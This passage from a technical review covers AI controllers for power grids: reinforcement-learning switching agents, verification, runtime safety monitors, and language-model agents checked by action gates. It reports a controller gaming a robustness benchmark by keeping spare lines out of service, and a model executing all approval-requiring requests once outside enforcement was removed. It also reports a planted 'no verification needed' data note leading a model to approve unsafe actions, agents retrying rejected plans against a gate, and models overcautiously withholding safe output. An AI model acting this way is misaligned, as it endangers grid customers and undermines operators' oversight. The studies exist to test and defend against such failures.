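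Different prompts or roles change what the agents attend to, but the same trained network still interprets every measurement. Two models from different developers make a better pair, although they may have learned the same errors from the same manuals. The most dependable system to pair with a language model is probably one that works in an entirely different way, such as a relay with a fixed threshold, preferably with its own sensor. An agent and its gate can also fail together when both receive the same false data, even if their software is very different.

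Shared inputs can cause trouble even if no controller makes a mistake. If the price of electricity drops sharply at 14:00, sixty agents built on sixty different models may all start charging their batteries in the same second. The data centres in Virginia also responded to one voltage signal. A random delay helps when decisions are not urgent. If 1,500 MW of batteries start charging at random times over ten minutes, demand rises by about 150 MW a minute, which a large grid can follow much more easily than a single jump. Protective actions usually cannot wait that long.

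Since the operator can't be sure of removing every shared defect, it should limit how much equipment one defect can affect. Suppose each of the sixty companies has 25 MW of batteries, and the grid can withstand a sudden change of 1,000 MW. A wrong command that switches one company's batteries from full discharge to full charge changes the balance by 50 MW, so the same command at all sixty sites would change it by 3,000 MW. No model should then control more than 20 sites, and the companies would need at least three models. If tests showed that two of those models often fail on the same cases, the operator would have to count them as one.

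Alternatively, the choice of model could be left open and an independent limiter installed at each site. If every battery could change by no more than 16 MW in ten minutes, all sixty together could shift the balance by at most 960 MW in that time. The limiters might themselves share a defect, but this would matter only if the agents also went wrong, and a simple limiter has little in common with a language model. The limit would sometimes prevent a profitable trade, but the 960 MW maximum would hold even if all sixty companies later moved to the same model.

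If a developer updates a model at every site on the same night, any new defect reaches all of them before anyone has seen the new version in service. Owners could update a few sites at a time and wait for some real disturbances in between, so that the old version still runs most of the equipment while the new one is tested. This protects only against defects that the update introduced, since both versions may share older ones. An outage at the company that hosts the model would still stop both versions.

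The operator can do none of this unless it knows which controllers share a model. The component tests for automatic schemes examine one scheme at a time, and an owner may not know what its neighbours have bought. Each owner could report the model and version behind its controller, the company that hosts it, the measurements it reads and the largest change it can make. The operator would then add up the megawatts behind each shared item and put the total on the contingency list as a single failure. If a supplier refuses to say which model it uses, the operator could count the controller as a copy of the most widely used model until its owner proves otherwise. Savalia notes that the Texas grid operator has a similar rule for data centres whose trip settings are in doubt. Planners assume that such a site disconnects whenever the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that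 it stays off, unless the owner shows that it can do better.

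## Reinforcement-learning controllers for the grid

Most learned controllers for power grids come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that score well. Many are designed to relieve overloaded lines by switching lines and substation connections. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) explains that switching is attractive because the circuit breakers it needs are already in place and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, whereas changing a power station's output costs money.

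Suppose damage cuts the limit of line 2-3 on the three-bus grid from 160 megawatts (MW) to 40. The line carries 50 MW, so it is now overloaded. Opening it removes the overload at no cost, because all 150 MW then flows over line 1-3, which can carry 160. But if line 1-3 then trips, nothing connects bus 1 to the customers. A controller scored only on present flows would still get the top score for opening line 2-3.

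### How a controller learns to switch

At each step, the controller receives the state of the grid, including the loading of every line, the output of every generator and the breaker positions. A neural network turns this state into a probability for each available action. The controller picks an action, the simulator calculates the new flows, and a reward formula scores the result. After many steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common baseline, also limits how much each adjustment changes the controller's choices, which keeps training stable.

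The controller's actions include opening or closing a line and rearranging a substation. A substation in these simulations has two busbars, and each line, generator or customer connects to one of them. While the busbars are coupled, they act as a single junction. If the controller separates them, power takes different routes. Six elements can be arranged in 64 ways, or 32 if mirror images are counted once, so the number of possible actions grows quickly with the size of the grid.

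Much of this work uses Grid2Op, the simulator behind the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. The French transmission operator RTE organises the competitions, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a paper by Artelys, one of the competitors. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that they ran every year from 2019 to 2023, starting with a 14-bus grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for several controllers that share a grid.

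An episode covers days or weeks of operation in five-minute steps. In the 2026 edition, a line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if its loading exceeds twice the limit. The episode ends early if the grid collapses, which in the simulator means the power-flow equations have no solution. Researchers mainly report how long the grid survives.

A controller can also be rewarded for keeping the grid running. Zetto and colleagues compared six reward formulas, and the best gave one point for every step on which the grid was still running. With this formula, the grid ran for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 for a formula that combined four goals. The best formula does not measure whether the grid could survive another failure.

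### Where the single-failure rule can enter

The most direct way to teach a controller the N-1 rule is to include it in the reward. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) does this on a nine-bus grid. At each step, the controller loses 25 points for every existing overload and half a point for every overload that would follow the loss of a single line. It also earns 20 times the damping ratio in points, where the damping ratio measures how quickly the grid's most persistent oscillation dies away. Raising that ratio by 2.5 percentage points therefore offsets the penalty for one predicted overload.

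A reward penalizes breaking N-1 but does not forbid it. In this case the controllers rarely incurred the penalty. The penalties reported for the worst of the ten trained controllers correspond to about 21 predicted overloads in 10,000 steps. That is a good result for training, but an operator applying the rule strictly would still have to block the actions that led to those states. The overload predictions also left out the loss of a generator.

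Training can include outages that occur in the simulation instead of predicted ones. Some L2RPN grids have a simulated opponent that disconnects lines without warning, so a controller practises recovering. In the 2026 edition, the opponent is due to strike each of three regions about every 32 hours, and it favours heavily loaded lines. However, it chooses from only 22 of the 186 lines, so a controller could do well without ever facing the loss of the other 164.

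A controller can also do well by keeping the opponent from attacking. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, noticed that the opponent cancels an attack in a region if one of its target lines there is already open. Their controller therefore holds one such line open in each region. Over 764 simulated weeks, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. The researchers disclose the tactic and point out that an attacker who could pick another line might exploit the lost redundancy. The controller thus did better by taking spare lines out of service, on a benchmark meant to reward robustness to outages.

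A third option is to simulate each candidate action before taking it, as an action gate does. Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulate ten minutes ahead, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates one step ahead. Neither simulation removes each remaining line in turn, so both are essentially base-case checks, although Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller prepares for outages announced in advance.

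These controllers would have had time for a full N-1 test. At the California operator's configured rate of 10,000 contingencies every two minutes, testing the loss of each of the 186 lines and 62 generators in the 118-bus competition grid would take about three seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes could run the full test on its chosen action, or on about 100 candidates to compare them. It could not test every possible action, because one version of that grid has 73,357 of them, and testing them all would take two and a half days.

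Learning is useful for shortlisting actions. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained a second neural network to predict the highest line loading after each action. Their controller chooses among the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loadings. These predictions assume that nothing else fails, but the same method could estimate the worst loading after any single outage. A gate could then simulate the best few candidates in full.

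N-1 can also serve as the final test, applied to every state the controller reaches. Of these studies, only the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues did this. Malik forced a line outage and recorded whether the controller coped, which tests recovery from that outage but not whether the grid is then ready for another.

Zetto and colleagues used the rule to filter the list of actions before training. This cut the list from 405 actions to 82, and the controller did worse than with a list of 203 that left out only mirror images. They suggest that the filter removed unusual arrangements that are sometimes the only way out of severe congestion. Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the grid at the time, so it is better to test an action when it is proposed than to ban it in advance.

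### The results from 2026

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, used none of these methods. They penalised present overloads and abnormal voltages. During training, a language model suggested better actions when the controller chose poorly, and the simulator checked each suggestion before the controller learned from it. The language model is not used after training.

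The table gives each study's main survival result. The grids and test conditions differ too much for a comparison between rows.

| Study | Buses | Survival | Baseline | Computing time | Where N-1 or outages enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 9 | No collapse in 50,000 steps | Idle unless a limit or N-1 check fails; survival not given | About 15 hours to train | Reward and final test |
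| Malik | 14 | 200 of 200 steps | Learned controller without a shield: 50 | Described as negligible | Forced outage in the test |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 | 98.4% of 8,064 steps | PPO: 91.8% | About 40 million training steps | Filter on actions, in one variant |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 | 2,017 of 2,017 steps | PPO: 1,679 | 0.03 milliseconds a step | None |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 | 1,774 of 2,017 steps | PPO: 1,391 | 0.9 milliseconds a step | Planned maintenance only |
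| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 | 435 of 2,017 steps | PPO: 113 | 32 milliseconds a step | Opponent's outages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 118 | 357 of 2,016 steps | Soft actor-critic, another learning method: 92 | 35 hours to train | None |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 | 706 of 764 weeks | Doing nothing: 152 | 99% of decisions under 0.77 seconds | Opponent's outages; simulation of announced ones |

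Two of these papers need some caution. Malik's still contains an instruction to replace two of its figures, so it reads as an unfinished draft. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1,028 steps on a 36-bus grid, more than the 864 steps they say an episode lasts, so the table omits that result.

The controller with the best results on the largest grid is not a learned one. Krame Kadurha and colleagues combine optimisation with simulation, and their controller completed 189 of 208 weeks in the competition's final test. When they added a network that proposed extra actions, it made no detectable difference, and a network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Dogoulis and Cordy likewise found that an engineered competition entry outlasted their controller on a 118-bus grid, surviving 718 steps. The entry took two and a half times as long to decide, but the extra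 time hardly matters to an operator with five minutes to spare.

### Why a high score is not N-1

A controller can keep a grid running for a long time in a state that fails N-1, because most of the time nothing trips. Suppose a controller holds the three-bus grid at 170 MW of exports from bus 1, which the grid cannot sustain if any line fails. If each of the three lines fails once a year, about 94% of weeks will pass without a failure, so the controller would complete a larger share of its weeks than the best controller in the table did on the 118-bus grid.

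The usual design makes this more likely. According to Zetto and colleagues, L2RPN controllers since 2019 have generally stayed idle until a line nears its limit. At 170 MW, the busiest line on the three-bus grid is only 71% loaded, so a controller that starts acting at 98% would do nothing to restore security.

Some of the controllers do not always pass even the weaker base-case check. With the controller by Zhang and colleagues, the 118-bus grid had at least one overloaded line in 0.4% of steps, or one step in every 20 hours of operation.

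Tests also sample only a few of the possible states. Dogoulis and Cordy used five unseen weeks for each grid. A controller that fails in 45% of weeks still has a 5% chance of completing all five, so a perfect score rules out only very high failure rates. Even after 208 perfect weeks, the failure rate could still be about one week in 70. The competition is harsher than real operation, so these rates do not apply directly to real grids, but real grids also need a far lower failure rate.

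The rare states that matter most for N-1 have little effect on training. If a dangerous combination appears in one episode out of 10,000, handling it badly barely changes the average reward, so training does little to correct the mistake. More examples may not be enough. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models specifically to predict which actions would help the grid survive an outage several hours later. These models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

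When the grid's layout changes, a controller trained on the old layout may encounter flows that were not in its training data. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network that calculates grid flows and, after training on 100 grids, needs half as much data to adapt to a new one. Getting accurate results on a completely unfamiliar layout without retraining remains an open problem.

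Conventional software can also fall out of date. On the competition's platform, the controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues kept using outage factors for the grid's original layout, because the platform did not update the object they came from. A more accurate simulation checked the candidate actions found with these factors, which probably limited the harm. A learned controller without such a check would have no comparable protection.

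### What a verifier can prove

Formal verification is the strongest way to address the problem of sampling, because it proves a statement about every state in a range instead of trying states one at a time.

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the output of the generator at bus 3, which must never fall below 20 MW. Its input, x, is the gap between actual and forecast demand, which can be anything from −10 to 10 MW:

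output = 22 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 5)

The max terms are a standard building block of neural networks. Considered separately, the first lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 5, so the output is at least 22 + 0 − 5 = 17 MW. This bound is too low to prove that the floor holds. The output never actually falls to 17 MW, though, because the second term is above zero only when the first is above 5.

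The verifier deals with this by splitting the range at x = 5. In the lower part, the second term is zero, so the output is at least 22 MW. In the upper part, the first term is at least 5, so the output is at least 22 + 5 − 5 = 22 MW. The floor therefore holds for every possible input, including untested ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a tool that works this way but uses sloping bounds, which fit more tightly. The tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

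An outside limiter could enforce such a simple floor without any proof. Verification is more valuable for limits that depend on the whole grid, such as the flow on a distant line. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) brought the method to power systems, using grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses and neural networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe, including for N-1 security. The method finds the range of states over which a neural network keeps giving the same answer, but this does not by itself show that the answer is correct.

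Line flows under the full AC equations were much harder to verify. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) reports that an earlier team could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) introduced a way to compute the worst violation across a whole set of limits at once, whereas earlier methods handled one limit at a time.

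*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent result, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Its networks take the demand at each bus and estimate the cheapest way to run the generators within all limits. The training score included bounds on the worst violation possible for any demand in the range, so the networks became safer as they learned. The researchers then verified every operating limit, which they say nobody had done at this scale. Verifying a limit here means proving the worst possible violation, which isn't always zero.

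Their proofs do not fully carry over to the real grid. The design that is easiest to verify predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates the flows from those voltages. Small voltage errors imply a slightly different demand from the real one, and the researchers accept a total mismatch of up to 1%. The proof therefore applies to the predicted state, which differs slightly from the one the real grid settles into. Their other design predicts only the generator settings and uses a conventional program to calculate the flows. This is closer to how a real grid works, but the standard verification tools cannot trace their bounds through the program's repeated calculations.

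The proofs also assume that nothing on the grid has failed. To prove N-1 for a grid with 1,000 lines, engineers would need to cover 1,000 more layouts, one for each failed line, and a controller that switches lines could still move the grid into a layout the proof does not cover. Stability is even harder to prove. *Closing the Loop* (2022) found the relation between a wind power hub's settings and its damping too complicated for a worst-case guarantee. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proofs for small systems but checks medium-sized ones with samples, because the computation a proof needs rises steeply with the size of the system.

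None of these results proves that a switching controller keeps a grid of realistic size within N-1. They are more useful for controllers that adjust generators or batteries on a fixed layout. Even then, a proof covers only one set of weights, so retraining the controller requires a new proof.

### A simple controller in reserve

With runtime assurance, the learned controller acts as long as the grid stays in a safe region, and a simple trusted controller takes over when the next action would move the grid outside it. The operator has to trust the simple controller and the monitor that triggers it, but doesn't have to trust the learned controller or prove anything about its neural network.

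Malik's experiments show that a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on its fallback, the response it substitutes for a blocked action. His monitor, called a shield, blocked any action predicted to load a line above 98% and did nothing instead. After a forced outage on the 14-bus grid, an ordinary learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps on average, and adding the shield raised this to 158. The shield blocked about 24 actions per episode, yet peak loading still averaged 114%. Doing nothing cannot relieve an overload that the outage has already caused. A redesigned controller with the same kind of shield survived all 200 steps, but the shield intervened only about once every four episodes, so it probably contributed little.

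The safe region should therefore contain only states from which the fallback can keep the grid within limits, even if a listed failure happens next. Conventional software does not automatically qualify as a fallback. In the local tests by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, an established optimisation program working alone completed 70 of 764 weeks, fewer than half as many as doing nothing. The same program was a valuable part of their full controller, which simulated the program's proposals before using them.

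When a controller acts in five-minute steps, a gate can simulate each chosen action with every listed failure. This is too slow for some equipment, such as batteries that adjust their output several times a second. Researchers are trying to speed up the calculation, and *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for AI models that replace the usual power-flow programs. The operator can also do the slow calculation beforehand, so that the monitor has only a very simple one to do.

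On the three-bus grid, with all lines in service, N-1 holds as long as bus 1 exports no more than 160 MW. The monitor only has to compare one measurement with one number. Suppose batteries replace the generator at bus 3 and supply the same 50 MW, and an AI adjusts them ten times a second. If demand is steady, the export rises only when the AI reduces the batteries' output. The monitor must act before the export reaches 160 MW, because the AI can keep making matters worse until the fallback has control:

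handover level = limit − measurement error − fastest change × total delay

Suppose the measurement can be wrong by 2 MW, and a limiter stops the AI from changing the batteries' output by more than 2 MW a second. If measuring, deciding and handing over take a total of three seconds, the handover level is 160 − 2 − 6 = 152 MW. Bus 1 already exports 150 MW, so the AI can use only 2 MW. Lowering the limit to 0.5 MW a second would let the AI use more of the grid's capacity, because the handover level would rise to 156.5 MW and leave it 6.5 MW.

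The fallback in this example returns the batteries to 50 MW, which it can do only if they still hold enough energy. If operators need half an hour to arrange another supply, the batteries must keep at least 25 megawatt-hours in reserve. The monitor has to track the stored energy as well as the export, because the AI could drain the batteries without exceeding any line limit.

When a line trips or someone switches a substation, the safe region changes. The 118-bus grid has 186 layouts with one line out and 17,205 with two, before counting substation changes. Engineers could calculate safe regions for the most likely layouts in advance and have the monitor hand over control whenever the current layout isn't one of them. Alternatively, the N-1 software could recalculate the region every two minutes while the AI moves within the latest version. Each version would need enough margin to cover changes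 in demand and wind before the next one, and it should expire if the next one doesn't arrive.

On a large grid the region may be too complicated to describe with a few numbers, but a neural network could estimate whether a state lies inside it. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to screen for several simultaneous failures on a 39-bus grid and made the screening 10 to 20 times faster. If such a monitor calls a safe state unsafe, the operator loses some money. If it calls an unsafe state safe, the protection is lost, so engineers should use a verifier to search for this error before the monitor goes into service. This search is feasible with the simplified DC model, in which every limit is linear, but much harder with the full AC equations.

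After a handover, the fallback should stay in control until someone has found out what went wrong. If the AI resumed as soon as the export fell below 152 MW, it could push the export back over the handover level. The two controllers might then alternate every few seconds and cause a new oscillation.

The handover is most likely just after a line trips, so engineers should test the fallback from the worst state the monitor allows, with each listed failure, one at a time, occurring at the moment of handover.

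## Language-model agents behind an action gate

A controller trained by reinforcement learning picks from a fixed set of switch positions and generator settings. A language model produces text, and it can write that a line is at 82% of its limit without having calculated anything. Developers of grid agents therefore usually leave the calculations to other software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model interprets a request and chooses which tools to call, a conventional solver does the calculation, and a gate checks the result against physical and operating limits. This gate controls which numbers reach the operator, whereas an action gate controls which commands reach the equipment.

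### What a solver does for the agent

*GridMind* shows how much a language model's answer depends on the solver it calls. The paper tested six models on a standard 118-bus grid, asking each to name the five most critical of 186 possible line or transformer outages. Five models gave the same list and the same worst overload, 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one element, and it reported 165%. The test had no reference answer. The other five models' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they all called the same solver on the same grid model.

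In a sample session on the same grid, the agent listed the same five elements as most critical but reported that no outage overloaded anything. The two results may come from different settings. The agent also warned the user that generation fell about 374 megawatts (MW) short of the 4,242 MW demand, but it ranked the outages and recommended reinforcements anyway. The mismatch may have been only a reporting error, one of the explanations the agent offered. A person reading a study can weigh such a warning, but an action gate should refuse every proposal until someone has resolved the mismatch.

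Giving an agent a solver also doesn't make it good at choosing remedies. Rojas and colleagues' contingency agent repaired 17 of 39 cases, although it cut total violations by about half.

A gate also should not rely on the agent to pass on what the solver found, when it can read the solver's output directly. In the benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues, agents had to find the worst pairs of outages, and a pair counted as reported only if the agent listed it and had run an exact calculation on it. The model Command-R's calculations uncovered 13% of the worst pairs, but its reports covered only 2%, because it submitted a report in just one of eight runs.

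### Limits on tools, steps and approvals

The simplest restriction on an agent is a list of permitted tools. *Grid-Orch* (2026) describes an agent that can reach its grid simulator only through 36 defined tools and cannot run code of its own.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, went further with an assistant for control rooms, connected to a model of the Greek transmission grid. Software outside the language model enforces four rules:

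- The agent can use only nine listed tools.
- It can take at most five steps per request.
- A person must approve any action with side effects.
- Every number in an answer must come from the solver's results or the request itself.

Each approval works once, for one user, one tool and one exact set of inputs, and by default it expires after five minutes.

The rules held in all 1,416 runs, in which four language models each attempted 118 tasks three times. When the outside software was removed, one of the models carried out all 45 requests that needed approval without waiting for it. Enforcing the rules took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, a negligible part of the about two seconds needed for the whole answer.

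These rules control how the agent works, but they don't test what an action would do to the grid. The three tools that needed approval ran an outage simulation or started a forecast, and none operated a switch. A proposal can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. In three of the main test's 590 runs, the request named two lines and the agent proposed simulating an outage of only one. An operator who approved that without reading it closely could mistake an N-1 result for an N-2 result.

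The five-minute expiry is much stricter than anything E.ON applied in 2006, but a line can trip ten seconds after the operator approves an action. If the agent could operate equipment, the gate would have to repeat its calculation at the moment the agent acted.

### A gate that simulates the action

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate that does test the effect on the grid. An agent may propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. The gate applies this rule:

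release = the command is well formed AND the predicted state is within limits

The gate predicts the state by applying the command to a copy of the grid model and solving the DC power flow. The state is within limits if the grid stays connected, no line exceeds its rating, every generator stays within its range, and the disconnected demand stays below set maximums, with a separate maximum for critical customers. If the command fails the check, the gate leaves the grid unchanged, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

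Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside these limits, assuming that every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model exactly predicts every quantity the limits refer to. This follows because the gate releases only commands whose predicted states are within the limits, those predictions match the real states, and no command can reach the equipment another way.

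An owner can largely satisfy the first two assumptions by giving the agent no credentials for the equipment. The assumption of exact prediction cannot hold on a real grid because measurements contain errors and the DC model omits voltage.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 branches. A random source made the proposals instead of a language model. Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under simulated attack and 6% of the time otherwise. In 500 trials under attack, it made 421 unsafe proposals. With no gate, all 421 went through. All 421 also passed a check that each command was correctly written. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases released 210, and TwinGridShield released none.

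The gate also blocked 40 unsafe proposals in the 500 trials without an attack, and it refused no safe ones. Half of all blocked proposals were attempts to open a line. A typical check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

### Why the zero says little about a real grid

Rafy labelled each proposal as safe or unsafe with the same model, ratings and limits that the gate used to judge it. The test could therefore record an unsafe release only if the gate's software had a bug. Suppose line 1-3 on the three-bus grid can carry only 140 MW, but the gate and the test both use a limit of 160 MW. An agent proposes to open line 1-2, which would put 150 MW on line 1-3. The gate releases the command, the line overloads, and the test records the action as safe.

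Rafy says that the zero result verifies the software, not the safety of a grid. A separate experiment kept the gate's model unchanged but judged the results against a grid with different loads or ratings. The table gives the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate released.

| Size of the error | Loads wrong in either direction | All line ratings too high in the gate's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
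| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors did less damage than rating errors because load errors at different buses partly cancelled, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. A rating error of nearly 20% is realistic for a single line. In 2003, the neighbouring utility's limit for the Sammis-Star line was 18% below the one FirstEnergy was using.

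These rates exclude trials in which the grid was already outside its true limits before the agent acted. With ratings wrong by 20%, there were 159 such trials out of 1,000, and the gate's model would have shown nothing wrong in them.

The gate never refused a safe action in this experiment. The rating errors could not have caused such a refusal, because they set limits too high, and any flow that exceeds a limit that is too high also exceeds the true one.

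A safety margin would help, as Rafy notes, but it would also make the gate reject more safe actions. On the three-bus grid, a 20% margin would reduce each line's limit from 160 to 128 MW. Bus 1 already exports 150 MW and the generator at bus 3 is at its maximum, so the grid would fail N-1 before the agent proposed anything. It would be better to find out the correct ratings.

An agent can also use the gate's explanation of a refusal to revise its plan and try again. Suppose the gate releases 5.63% of unsafe proposals, the rate for 20% load errors, and an agent keeps sending different unsafe proposals until one passes. If the attempts were independent, the chance of one passing would be 25% within five attempts and 69% within twenty. Real attempts would share load errors, so the true figures would differ, but the gate should still limit how often an agent may revise a rejected plan. The five-step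 limit in the Greek control-room assistant would do this, but only if the agent could not start a new request.

TwinGridShield checks only the base case of the state after the action. It does not then remove each remaining line and generator, so it would release both proposals that failed N-1 on the three-bus grid. The test also labelled as safe any action that would cause trouble only after a further failure, so the count of 421 excludes such actions. Rafy lists contingency analysis as future work.

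### A gate that takes its own readings

The errors in Rafy's experiment were accidental. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, examined what happens when somebody falsifies the measurements that both the agent and the gate rely on. The agent then proposes an unsafe action and the gate approves it. Their agreement is not evidence that the action is safe, because the same false data misled both of them, which is a common-cause failure.

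The test used a simulated feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar plants. A feeder is the local network that carries power from a substation to customers. Operators had capped the plants' output because too much solar power raises the voltage, which had to stay between 95% and 105% of normal. Each request asked to raise the cap for a few plants. Xia kept the true grid in one simulation and gave the gates a separate model, built from records and noisy measurements, so this test could detect errors that Rafy's main test could not.

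All 1,654 requests were deliberately close to the limit. The safe ones would have brought the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95%, and the unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%.

The conventional gate ran a full AC power flow and a statistical test for inconsistent measurements. With unfalsified data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. When the solar plants' readings were false but consistent enough to pass the statistical test, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

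Xia's gate also reads four customer meters, which report through a separate channel, at the places where the model predicts the largest rise in voltage. It approves a request only if, at every one of them:

metered voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit

Suppose the true voltage at a house is 104% of normal, but false data have lowered the estimate to 102%, and the request would add 2 percentage points. The conventional gate predicts 104% and approves. Xia's gate uses the meter reading of 104%, so it predicts 106% and refuses.

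If the request passes, the gate allows a quarter or half of the increase as a trial and checks that the voltage rises as predicted before allowing the rest. With both steps, the gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests when the data was false, and none of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase in the records | Safe requests refused, correct data |
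| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Conventional, 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Conventional, 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent meters and trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The gate also refused more safe requests, 22% instead of 3%. This overstates the refusal rate in normal use, because every safe request in the test was within about 1% of the limit. With the meter check alone, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit, but only 1% of those farthest from it. A safety margin worked much less well. Even a 1% margin blocked every safe request in the test and still let through 22% of the unsafe ones.

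Adding meters made the gate approve fewer unsafe requests but refuse more safe ones. With one meter, it approved 19% of unsafe requests under false data and refused 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% and refused 37%. Refusals rose because each extra meter is another chance for a small measurement error to cross the limit.

For claims about a single voltage, letting the meter reading overrule the state estimate worked better than feeding the same four readings into the estimator. When Xia adjusted both methods to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the direct check approved 8% of the unsafe requests and the estimator's version approved 32%. The estimator finds the state that best fits all its measurements, so it blended the four genuine readings with the false ones and corrected only about a sixth of the error.

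The gate was weaker against an attacker who knew its design. Its first version approved 87% of unsafe requests in this case, because part of its prediction still relied on the falsified data. Xia changed the prediction to start from the operator's own settings, which reduced the figure to 20%. The estimator with the same meters approved 78%, but 20% is still far too high for a gate facing a determined attacker.

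Wrong records were harder to overcome than false measurements. A feeder carries power on three conductors, called phases, and some small solar plants connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase for a plant, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase. The gate may also read the wrong meters, because the meters' phases come from the same records. The gate approved 12% of unsafe requests in these cases. The statistical test caught a switch recorded in the wrong position, but the conventional gate then refused every safe request too, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the record.

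Reading the meters takes minutes, so this kind of gate suits changes that can wait, such as raising a solar cap. It could not protect a battery that changes its output every second.

### How the language models behaved

Xia then had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide the requests. The models could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a change, read up to twelve meters and make one trial step. At first they worked without a gate.

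The models did much better than the conventional gate, although Xia had expected them to fail in the same way because they had the same estimate and the same grid model. They read the meters in at least 89% of cases without being told to, and when the readings disagreed with the estimate, they usually reduced the request, refused it or passed it to a person. None of the 174 unsafe requests with false data led to a violation, whereas a simple script that trusted the estimate approved all of them.

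This caution was easy to weaken. When the data included a note saying that no verification was needed, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When the phase records were wrong, Haiku committed four violations and Sonnet one, each in 23 unsafe requests. Writing the checking procedure into the prompt did not reliably help. With wrong phase records, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These numbers are too small to show a real change.

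Eight violations occurred with no procedure in the prompt and no gate. Applying Xia's gate to the same decisions removed seven of them.

The models were also more cautious than they needed to be. With correct data, they allowed only 68–76% of the extra solar output that would have been safe. The trusting script with Xia's gate behind it allowed 96% and still caused few violations. For this narrow task, the language models mainly added caution, and the gate provided most of that caution while allowing more of the safe solar output.

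In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Violations did not fall when Xia then made the gate's approval compulsory. In 164 unsafe cases, Haiku caused 10 violations when the gate was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14. Chance could easily produce these differences. In nearly every violation, the model had consulted the gate and the gate had wrongly approved the action, mostly because the phase records were wrong.

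There is little evidence that a well-behaved model can do without a compulsory gate. The two models approved only 23 actions without the gate's agreement. None caused a violation, but 23 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in eight. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary and none when it was compulsory. An operator who tests a controller by assuming its worst command has to plan for an agent that behaves like that script, even if today's models rarely do. Making the gate compulsory reduced safe solar output by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet.

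### Errors passed from one agent to another

Some designs divide the work among several agents. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a chain of three agents on a rural network. One forecast demand and solar output, one estimated the voltages, and one set the batteries and solar plants. The study inserted errors at each stage.

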